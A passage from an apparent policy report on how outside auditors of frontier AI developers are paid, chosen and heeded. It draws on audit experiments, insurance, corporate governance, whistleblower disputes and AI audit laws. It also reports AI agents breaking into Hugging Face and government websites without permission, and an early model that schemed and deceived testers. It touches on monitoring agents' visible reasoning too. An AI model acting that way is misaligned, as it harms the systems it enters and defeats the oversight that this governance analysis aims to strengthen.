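2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

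Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some of the ordinary plants, whose auditors did not expect it. The table compares the two systems. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

| Measure | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings for airborne particles that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Readings for airborne particles that rechecks put just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
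| Readings falsely reported as legal, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |

At the ordinary plants, auditors reported that 7% of the readings for airborne particles were over the limit, while the rechecks found 59%. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants that could not dismiss them, so the improvement did not come only from more honest firms joining the scheme.

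About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The dirtiest plants cut pollution most because the board mainly penalised extreme violations. It threatened to close plants or had their power cut off in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was up to one and a half times the limit. The average difference also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group, and it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the top 1% of readings are capped.

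Duflo and colleagues introduced the reform as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which hints that the bonus mattered, but they had not randomised its timing. They also doubt that the parts would work well alone. A plant could secretly pay an assigned auditor if no one checked the readings, and rechecks would do little if plants still preferred lenient auditors.

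Duflo and colleagues estimate the gross cost at about $1,300 a plant and the benefits at $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the colleges might have begun to collude with auditors if the scheme had lasted longer.

### What carries over to AI

The model is easier to apply to AI than the remedy is. A second team can measure emissions from the same chimney and should get a similar number. It can also send the same thousand requests to the same version of an AI model and count the refusals. But if an auditor concludes from internal records that no model has tried to work against its developer, a second team might read the same records and reasonably disagree. A bonus for agreeing with the second team would then reward auditors for guessing its conclusion.

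Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and any of them could measure wastewater. AI evaluators are few and specialised, so random assignment might send experts in biological weapons to look for deceptive behaviour. A new auditor would also need months to understand a frontier developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when auditors have to learn a client's affairs, and this would help with AI too. They add that reputation may work better in markets with few audit firms, though recent American history suggests that reputation is not enough without a regulator.

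Most AI developers can still refuse an evaluator without penalty, whereas an industrial plant in Gujarat that submitted no audit risked losing its water and electricity.

### How AI evaluators are funded

Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators currently get their funding from philanthropy and from the developers they assess. In January 2026 they estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo had about 15 to 20.

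An evaluator funded by grants doesn't need fees from developers, but it still has other ties to them. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to their models and free computing credits, which are valuable to an organisation that needs to run frontier models for thousands of hours. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access to future models, which may discourage harsh findings. Even an evaluator that takes no fees can lose most of its work if a developer stops cooperating. In the model, V therefore includes access as well as money.

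Auditors can also have ties to AI companies through their investors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works with Anthropic's rival OpenAI. Goodfire could therefore have an interest in playing down OpenAI's faults or in exaggerating them. Board members can connect organisations too. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI risks, sits on METR's board, according to the biographies in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist. These ties don't show that anyone has softened a finding, but readers need to know about them to judge the findings, so Brundage and colleagues want to require auditors to disclose their financial relationships.

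### Making auditors pay for mistakes

One remedy lets the client keep hiring the auditor but makes leniency more expensive for the auditor. An auditor usually has to pay damages only if it was careless. Under strict liability, it would pay whenever its approval turned out to be wrong, however careful it had been. After the rating agencies' failure in 2008, some legal scholars argued that negligence was too weak a standard and favoured strict liability, with caps and other limits to keep the liability bearable.

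Langenbucher argues that copying this idea from finance would not work for AI. Financial gatekeepers work within established rules. An accountant, for example, can check a company's books against long-standing standards. The rules for AI are still changing, so an AI auditor might approve a model under this year's best test and be held liable when next year's test finds a flaw. AI auditors would also be certifying products, where a bad certificate can lead to injuries as well as investors' losses.

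An auditor with 30 staff cannot pay a $1 billion claim, so raising its legal liability beyond its assets would not increase L further. Higher liability might also drive cautious evaluators out of the field, leaving the work to the few firms rich enough to take the risk. Langenbucher prefers accreditation and independence rules modelled on those for Europe's notified bodies, and a committee inside each client to deal with the auditor. But TÜV was a notified body, so her model also needs tough inspection rules.

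### Taking the choice away from the client

The other remedies reduce the client's power to reward or punish the auditor, and each gives someone else power in return.

| Remedy | Main cost | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | New auditors have to learn the company from the beginning | Whoever decides which auditors enter the draw |
| Pooled fees | A charge on all developers | Whoever sets the charge and the auditors' pay |
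| Public grants to private auditors | Taxes | The officials who renew the grants |
| Public auditors | Taxes, and specialists who could earn more at a developer | The government |
| Compulsory insurance, with auditors working for the insurer | Premiums, and possibly more risk-taking by insured companies | Insurers |

Pooled fees would probably cost the industry little. For example, a 0.1% charge on a hypothetical developer with annual revenue of $50 billion would raise $50 million, five times the budget of the US government's testing centre. But if developers could still pick their auditors, lenient auditors would still get more work, so a pool makes most sense if auditors are assigned at random. It also matters who runs the pool, because developers running it jointly could cut off funding to every strict auditor at once, which no single client can do today.

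*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, examines when the government should do the auditing itself. It draws on nine regimes, including aircraft safety, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear power stations, and develops a three-step test based on the industry, the demand for audits and the type of audit. Independence matters most where risks are uncertain and could hurt outsiders, where claims are expensive to verify and where the auditor sees sensitive information. Speed and efficiency matter more in a large market with many companies, because a public body would struggle to keep up.

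The nuclear power industry is concentrated, and its risks are catastrophic. Public bodies judge the cybersecurity evidence and share the work of collecting it with the companies' own staff. A slow public auditor is tolerable in this industry because it has few companies to examine. By the same reasoning, concentration among frontier AI developers makes public auditing more practical.

Stein and colleagues would have public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that examine a model's internal calculations. Private auditors under public oversight could check governance and security, and run tests that only involve sending requests to a model. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this work. The study describes how existing regimes divide the work but does not measure how well they perform, so it is weaker support for public auditing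 than the evidence from Gujarat is for the reform there.

A public auditor does not depend on developers' fees, but it does depend on a budget and answer to a political superior. The Commerce Department, for example, did not publish the evaluation it cited to defend its order on Fable 5. If one department both tests models and decides who may use them, its testers may come under pressure to find what their superiors want. Leaving some tests to private auditors, as Stein and colleagues propose, would at least allow someone outside the government to disagree.

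### Letting an insurer choose

*Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an Institute for Law & AI essay published in AI Frontiers, objects to the leading proposals for independent verification organisations because developers would typically select and pay them. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk has money at stake. An insurer that accepts a lenient report charges too little and loses money when claims arrive, so it wants an accurate auditor regardless of what the developer wants.

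An insurer with many clients also has a reason to pay for safety research that no single developer would fund. The Institute for Law & AI compares such an insurer to a company that insures a whole neighbourhood and so gets most of the benefit from measures that protect everyone.

Insurance can also make companies more reckless, because someone else pays for their accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm by more than this recklessness increases it. Insurers can make clients bear part of each loss, charge risky clients more, inspect them or refuse to cover them. But they have also set prices too low in order to win customers, and encouraged clients to comply superficially or hide information to avoid liability. An insurer that competes for developers' business has a conflict of interest similar to the auditor's.

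Trout proposes a single specialised insurer to cover a few large developers against catastrophes, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. Developers could not meet the insurance requirement with a pure captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers. Trout works for AIUC, which would benefit from demand for AI insurance, though he states that the company did not fund the research.

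Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a related scheme in which developers share responsibility for one another's catastrophic failures and might form mutuals, as many of the largest American law firms have done. Each would then lose money from a rival's carelessness and so have a reason to want strict inspections.

A mutual insurer with a monopoly might judge risk well, but it would be another central body, owned by the established developers. If the law required developers to carry insurance, the mutual could keep a newcomer out by refusing to cover it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that nearly all major oil ports similarly require tankers to carry liability insurance. When tankers carrying Iranian oil could not get it, they could not unload, and Iran's exports collapsed. A government with influence over the only AI insurer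 could stop a developer in the same way, without needing a licensing law.

### Losses too large to insure

Insurance works best for harms that are frequent enough to measure and small enough to pay for. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) standard practice. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, also look at cyber insurance but doubt that making developers liable for all harm is the best route to safety. Even if Tech Policy Press is right about this, cyber insurers can learn which precautions work from the many claims they receive, while insurers covering AI catastrophes may receive no claims until the first one happens.

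Suppose an insurer believes the chance of a disaster is 0.1% a year when it is really 1%. It charges a tenth of the correct premium, yet it has a 61% chance of going 50 years without a claim. During that time it would look better run than a rival that charged the correct premium, and it would win the rival's customers.

Liability scales automatically with risk, as the Institute for Law & AI argues in its comments on a California policy report (*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2025), but only up to what the company and its insurer can pay. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* imagines an AI system that kills a million people, which would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. The company would then have no financial reason to care whether the death toll was one million or two.

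At $10 million a death, that disaster would cost $10 trillion. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, and that the developer and its insurer could pay $100 billion between them. A precaution that halved the risk would prevent an average of $5 billion of harm a year but save the two companies only $50 million. If it cost $1 billion a year, neither company would have a financial reason to pay for it, and an auditor working for the insurer would have little reason to recommend it.

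Noema's remedy is punitive damages, which courts could add when a smaller accident nearly became a disaster. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a regular return but let the developer's victims claim the investors' money if a defined disaster happens. Bonds could raise more capital than insurers have, though still far less than $10 trillion. Investors would also want someone to rate the risk, and if the developer paid for the rating, the problem with rating agencies would recur.

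When American nuclear power began, an accident could likewise have caused more damage than any operator could pay for. As the blogger aashishreddy explains, the Price-Anderson Act made operators buy as much private insurance as they could get, which led insurers to form a pool. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all reactor operators contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion, and Congress decides how to handle any further losses. Operators also need a licence from a federal regulator with inspectors at every plant, so insurers have never had to judge alone whether a reactor is safe to run.

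## From an auditor's finding to a decision

An auditor at an AI company can usually only report what it has found, whereas a federal inspector at an American nuclear plant works for an agency that can order the reactor to shut down. Whether the auditor's report delays a release depends on people inside the company or, if they ignore it, on outsiders with some power over the company.

### From the safety team to the board

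Suppose an auditor finds that the software monitoring a new model for hacking attempts did not run for a week in May. The finding goes first to the safety team, which checks its own logs and judges how much the gap matters. A committee of senior staff weighs the finding with other evidence and recommends release, delay or more safeguards. The chief executive makes the decision, which the board may overrule.

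The table shows who fills these roles at two companies. The first two rows are based on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, and either company may have reassigned a role since.

| Role | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Advises on the risks | Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff | Responsible scaling officer |
| Decides on a release | Chief executive or his delegate | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer |
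| Can overrule that decision | Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation | Board of directors |
| Chooses the people who can overrule it | The foundation's board, which picks its own members | A trust for four of the seven directors, shareholders for the rest |

The lower levels at OpenAI have changed often. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that the head of the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, left that post in 2025, less than a year after his predecessor. By then OpenAI had spread the work over several teams and put all safety governance under the advisory group, whose leaders serve one-year terms. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the preparedness team in July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.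 Even if OpenAI is right, an auditor who returns after a year may find nobody who remembers why the last finding mattered.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that appoints the company's directors and can remove them. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted this structure on several conditions. One was that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee could order safety measures and stop a release even if it met the company's own thresholds. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He sat on the foundation's board but not on the company's, while most of the foundation's other directors, including Sam Altman, sat on both.

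On paper, the committee has the power to refuse, which most outside auditors lack. It is weaker on the other conditions for independence, because it depends largely on OpenAI's staff for information and because the chief executive whose decisions it reviews was a director of the foundation when the structure began.

Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026) points out that the committee's decisions are not public, so outsiders can't tell how it has used its power. In September, a report on the Chinese portal 凤凰网, *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), attributed the final decision on the Astra release to the committee and said Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's security incidents.

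Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots, joined the committee that month. In Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked people to judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. That standard makes sense for his own committee too, since having a respected member proves little if nobody can see how he votes.

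### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its flotation, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' interests with a wider purpose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to hold the directors to that purpose and, according to Financial Express, is meant to have five independent trustees. Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026) reports that Stubbs joined in October.

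Persuading the trustees that a release was dangerous would not by itself allow an auditor to stop it. The trustees choose most of the directors, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the prospectus gives them no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. They would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them with others who would act. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can also stop company decisions. If it can do this without going through the board, that power matters far more to an auditor than the power to elect directors.

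A vacancy can remove the trust's majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists the seven board seats as they stood in early October, before the flotation. The trust had filled three of its four seats, and the other three directors were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and a director elected by investors. If the two groups had disagreed, the vote would have been tied three to three. Dario Amodei breaks ties as chief executive, so the trust could have lost a vote about his own decision.

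The founders may be able to overrule the trust too. The trust's agreement is not public, but in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's filing to mean that the founders and employees could do it together. He thinks the trust will matter more after enough founders leave, and that it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The board's safety and risk committee fits that description. According to KSL, its two members were the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Both have run large organisations, but neither is an AI researcher, so they need someone to explain what an auditor's finding means.

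### A promise to pause, and its replacement

From 2023 to 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company in advance to act on some findings. If a model reached a given level of dangerous ability and the matching safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would not deploy it or continue to train it. An auditor who showed that the safeguards failed would not have needed to convince anyone that a pause was a good idea, because the company had already committed to one.

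In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise. Just Security quotes the company's chief scientist saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Under the new version, Anthropic publishes plans for safety work and regular reports on risk, but it does not promise to stop when it lacks a significant lead over its rivals. A finding that the safeguards fail now goes into an assessment, where the company can weigh it against what its competitors are doing.

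The reason for the change is serious. If only the careful companies stop, the less careful ones build the most capable systems. But every developer can say this about the others, and if they all do, nobody stops. The episode also shows that the original promise could do little to bind a company that was free to rewrite it, since auditors can hold a developer to its own policy only until the developer changes it.

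On 30 November, Anthropic postponed training by six weeks on its own, although Mowshowitz took the October filing to mean that the company would not pace its development unless the whole industry did. Anthropic chose when to delay and for how long, and no auditor could have required the delay.

### Staff who object

Employees are badly placed to oversee a company that pays them and can dismiss them, but they know more than any auditor does, and a developer can't easily replace hundreds of them. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, staff at the leading developers signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the US government to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. In a post reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, counted 1,386 signatories and guessed that they made up 8–10% of all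 staff at frontier developers. Her later letter with her colleagues Korbak and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, puts the number of signatories from OpenAI at 394, more than a quarter of the total.

Altman and Amodei both endorsed pacing in September. By then a researcher at Anthropic had publicly resigned and the Hugging Face investigation had appeared, so the letter was one cause among several. The letter called for a government to act. Its signatories did not say they would refuse to work on a model, which was the only way to stop a release without anyone else's agreement.

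Warnings by individuals are easier to ignore. Months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) traces this account to a letter by twenty House Democrats, which itself relies on The New York Times. On the day of the letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the records of the break-in, its new monitors raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead. That is encouraging, although the engineers who built the monitors already knew what kind of attack to look for.

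The law protects some of these employees. Since January 2026, California has banned frontier developers from punishing staff who work on serious safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger. The report must go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. Private evaluators such as METR are not included, so an engineer who tells METR about the same danger depends on the employer's permission, even if METR is working in the company's offices.

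### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI and three of its former researchers disagree about whether that permission existed. Tomek Korbak was the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. OpenAI dismissed all three around the start of October 2026.

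All three had campaigned to keep the reasoning of AI models visible. Many models write out their steps, known as the chain of thought, before they answer, and researchers read them to catch misbehaviour. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside investigator of the break-in. A week later the company dismissed them, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's account.

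OpenAI says that the researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that each had done so more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company described a significant breach of trust that the researchers' letter left out. It added that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, keeps employment matters private, and was already finalising contracts with outside assessors. It did not approve of using Signal, the messaging app, for this work, but said that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The company also agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, including the call for embedded auditors.

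Korbak and Balesni link their dismissals to outside evaluators. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which was his job, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that he believes the real cause was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says he heard that he had been speaking too much to safety organisations. He also says that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. OpenAI told Wang she was dismissed for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says that the company had ignored her request to remove her access, and that she opened only one sensitive message, by mistake, and reported it within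 minutes. All three deny giving confidential information to outsiders, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

The two sides agree about many of the events but disagree about what the rules allowed and whether something else happened that OpenAI has not disclosed. The company may have good legal reasons for its silence, but nobody outside can test its claim while it stays silent. In its favour, it had tolerated public criticism from these researchers for months, and in November it signed contracts with four outside assessors, including METR. But it also removed, all at once, the people who had done the most to bring outsiders in, without a written explanation that any of them could answer.

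The effect on other staff is the same whoever is right. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. Employees who don't know what they may say will hold back even what is allowed, so an auditor who relies on interviews learns less. Korbak wants companies to write down how staff may deal with auditors. OpenAI's later contract with Apollo contains such rules, though they are strict.

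### Fewer people, and more summaries

Staff can object only while the work needs them. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of Forethought argue that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, who can refuse, and that AI systems could replace them. The same reasoning applies to a developer that automates its research. Suppose that each person on a dangerous project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person does so is 99% with 500 people, but 18% with 20 people and many AI agents.

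The dates are uncertain. Christiano cites OpenAI's prediction that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, and himself thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. The agents also might not stay silent. A developer could train them to report wrongdoing, and an auditor can search the written records they leave, which is impossible with a loyal employee's thoughts. But the developer decides what to train them to report, and the records help only if the scratchpads stay readable, so the dispute over the visibility of reasoning is about more than technical preference.

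Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that the people in charge may keep the formal right to decide, but the practical power to govern passes to whoever filters their information. He calls this process "chancellorization", after the ministers of imperial China. Under the Tang dynasty, emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military messages past a slow civil service. The eunuchs began to choose which reports the emperor saw first, and in time became more powerful than the chancellor. Under the Ming, officials drafted the emperor's replies, and approving a draft was much less work than writing a new one. An AI system that searches the files, summarises them and drafts the decision combines the role of the Tang eunuchs with that of the Ming officials.

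Niu also tested a version of the claim with data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. In the years after a country's online public services improved, a public database was less likely to record any AI failure there. A rise of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 index of online services went with a fall of about ten percentage points in that likelihood. Among countries with recorded failures, better online services did not go with fewer recorded failures. Niu takes this as a sign that efficient administrations absorb failures before the public hears of them.

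The evidence is thin. The main estimate misses the usual standard of statistical significance, and the version that meets it depends on six countries. The index is also published only every two years. Niu concedes that the same pattern would appear if efficient states were safer, but his two best examples are of harm in efficient states. Automated systems in Australia and the Netherlands wrongly accused large numbers of people of owing money or committing fraud, and the harm attracted little public attention for years.

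His study concerns governments, but findings pass through a company in a similar way. Suppose that an auditor's report contains one alarming detail, and that each of four people who summarise it for the next has an 80% chance of keeping that detail. It reaches the board 41% of the time, even if nobody lies or means to hide anything. Niu proposes recording what each stage left out and why, so that a reviewer can look for patterns. An auditor with the right to address the board directly would avoid the problem altogether, so evaluators have good reason to insist on that right. Auditors who use AI agents to read a company's files, as the Hugging Face investigators did, also need to watch for important details that the agents may leave out.

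### Routes outside the company

If the company does nothing, the auditor can publish, as far as its contract allows. METR published a report on the Hugging Face break-in, and Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, told the Wall Street Journal that it had been a turning point for him. His resignation drew in politicians and the public, and within days Amodei and Altman had promised to admit outside evaluators. The report did not lead any company to cancel a launch, but it probably did more to change the companies' practices than any private recommendation could have.

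A regulator can turn a finding into an order. In June the US government cut off two Anthropic models the day after Amazon, which was not an auditor, reported a flaw. Reporting to a regulator is fast, but the auditor loses control of what happens next. An auditor who expects officials to overreact may hesitate to tell them about a moderate flaw.

Courts act more slowly and usually after the harm. For example, a New Mexico court found that Meta had broken the state's consumer law through poor child safety practices, according to Just Security. An audit can help the people who sue, because it shows that the company knew about a danger. For the same reason, a cautious legal department may prefer to have no written finding, or no audit at all.

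Customers can make an audit a condition of buying. If all forty hospitals that want Tern, the hypothetical X-ray model, refuse to sign until an auditor has tested it, the developer will probably arrange a test. But hospitals will care most about misread scans, because those hurt their own patients. They have much less reason to pay for an audit of whether a general-purpose model could help someone attack a power station.

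Investors have the least influence just after a company has raised a great deal of money. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its flotation and a simultaneous private sale, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). A shareholder worried by an audit can sell, but another investor buys the shares and the company keeps its money. Some of the large shareholders are also suppliers. Broadcom, which bought about $1 billion of stock, sells Anthropic computing equipment and offers it finance, so a pause could cost it money both as a shareholder and as a supplier. Lenders may gain influence later. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, far more than it has raised, and lenders could ask for an audit before they provide the rest.

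### What compulsory audits achieved elsewhere

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has allowed employers to screen candidates with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If it selects 40% of men and 24% of women, for example, the ratio is 0.6, below the 0.8 that American regulators often treat as a warning sign. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that does both complies even if the ratio is 0.6, though it may be breaking other laws.

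In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues report that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does so. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an employer that posted nothing is ignoring the law or has no tool that the law covers.

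The state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found that the department in charge had received two complaints in two years. The department had checked 32 companies and identified one violation. The comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Job applicants who never learn that software rejected them can't complain about it, so enforcement that relied on complaints was bound to find few violations.

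The European Union's Digital Services Act went further by requiring companies to respond to their auditors. Under Article 37, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the report includes recommendations, and the company has a month to say how it will carry them out or why it won't. Most of the first reports, published in late 2024, were by large accountancy firms that the platforms had chosen. Auditors found breaches at several platforms, which published their replies and continued to operate.

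It is hard to credit these audits with the enforcement that followed. The European Commission fined the social network X €120 million in December 2025, partly over misleading verification badges. But it had opened that case two years earlier and published its preliminary conclusions in July 2024, months before the first audit reports appeared. The audits may still have led platforms to correct smaller faults, and they give the Commission a yearly list of areas to investigate.

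Meta's Oversight Board is an example of an outside body with the power to decide. It reviews Meta's decisions to remove or keep individual posts, and its rulings bind the company. In one case, the board overturned Meta's removal of a video in which the Taiwanese authorities warned people about scams, and Meta restored it. One of the board's founding members, writing in Just Security, acknowledges its defects: Meta is its only funder and chose many of its first members, and the board's wider recommendations are not binding. The board's power is also limited. Restoring one video costs Meta nothing, and the board has no say over whether Meta launches a product.

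### Whether an outside audit has changed a release

The nearest public case to an outsider's finding changing a decision is that of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. In the model's safety report, Anthropic wrote that Apollo Research had tested an early version, found that it schemed and deceived people at high rates, and advised against deploying it even inside the company. Anthropic released a later version. It might well have fixed the fault without Apollo, since by its own account its staff had seen much the same behaviour in the same early version. When government testers found flaws before a launch, developers fixed them and then released the model.

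Other cases may have gone unreported, because contracts keep many findings confidential and a company that postpones a launch does not have to say why.

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it gave a reason that came from its own researchers. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The timing helped the researchers, whose test result might have met more resistance in a quieter month. OpenAI had paused its most advanced training the week before, after admitting that its agents had entered government websites without permission, and its president was due at the White House the next day.

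The researchers also had advantages that no outside auditor had at the time. They could test the model without negotiating access, and they worked for the people who made the decision. If those people had released the model anyway, the law would have protected the researchers in reporting the danger to California's attorney general, provided it was specific and substantial enough. Under the terms of that summer's pilot, an outside auditor would have needed OpenAI's permission to publish the details.

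## Laws that license or require auditors, and whether they centralise again

Legislators can make audits compulsory so that auditors don't need a developer's permission, and they can license auditors to try to keep out bad ones. But someone then has to decide what counts as a good audit and who may carry one out, and whoever decides may become a new centre of power.

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that private regulators compete to oversee AI companies. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate. It would work as follows:

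1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits. An earlier paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), specifies several for each field, so that they have to compete.
3. Every developer must buy the services of one of them and submit to its rules.
4. The private regulator works out how its clients should reach the outcomes, and can impose requirements or collect fines if the government has authorised it to.
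5. The government checks whether the private regulators are achieving the outcomes.

Competition between private regulators is meant to attract money and skilled people to regulation and to produce better methods. One might inspect training records, for example, while another runs monitoring software on its clients' servers. A developer would choose whichever reached the required outcome at the lowest cost.

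A developer can also save money by choosing a regulator that doesn't check carefully. The government's check on outcomes is supposed to prevent this, and could for common harms. Suppose the government requires Tern, the invented X-ray model, to misread no more than 2% of scans. An official who rechecks 1,000 scans would expect about 20 errors if the regulator is doing its job, and 40 if the regulator has let the rate rise to 4%. That difference is too large to plausibly be chance. But catastrophes are too rare to check this way, a problem insurers also face. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which takes the expertise it had hoped to leave to the market.

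*Both eyes open* (2023) models this competition and finds that if the government rewards private regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour, companies learn to adjust their conduct to how closely they are watched, and regulators have little reason to improve. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have caught. That again requires a government that can discover what they missed. The paper also raises the question of whether start-ups in this market could avoid being bought by the AI companies they regulate.

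### California's SB 813

California considered a scheme of this kind and enacted a much weaker one. In 2025, legislators replaced the text of SB 813, a bill about occupational therapists' patient records, with a plan for private bodies to certify AI models. They then rewrote the plan several times. Later versions call these bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs), meaning bodies that a government designates as qualified to assess AI systems.

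| Version | Who would designate the private bodies | What they would do | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI version | Attorney general | Certify and decertify models | A certificate is a defence to liability |
| Next version | Attorney general | Certify and decertify models | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | Certify and decertify models | No special protection |
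| June 2026 | A state agency, using the commission's criteria | Assess whether models go well beyond the legal minimum | No special protection |
| Enacted, September 2026 | A state agency | Assess risks for developers that hire them | An audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case |

The defence in the first AI version would have moved decisions from the courts to private certifiers. If a certified model injured someone, the developer could have answered the claim by producing its certificate. The certifier would have decided in advance what a judge or jury normally decides after hearing about the harm. Under the next version, the injured person could have tried to prove that the developer was careless, which is difficult without access to its records.

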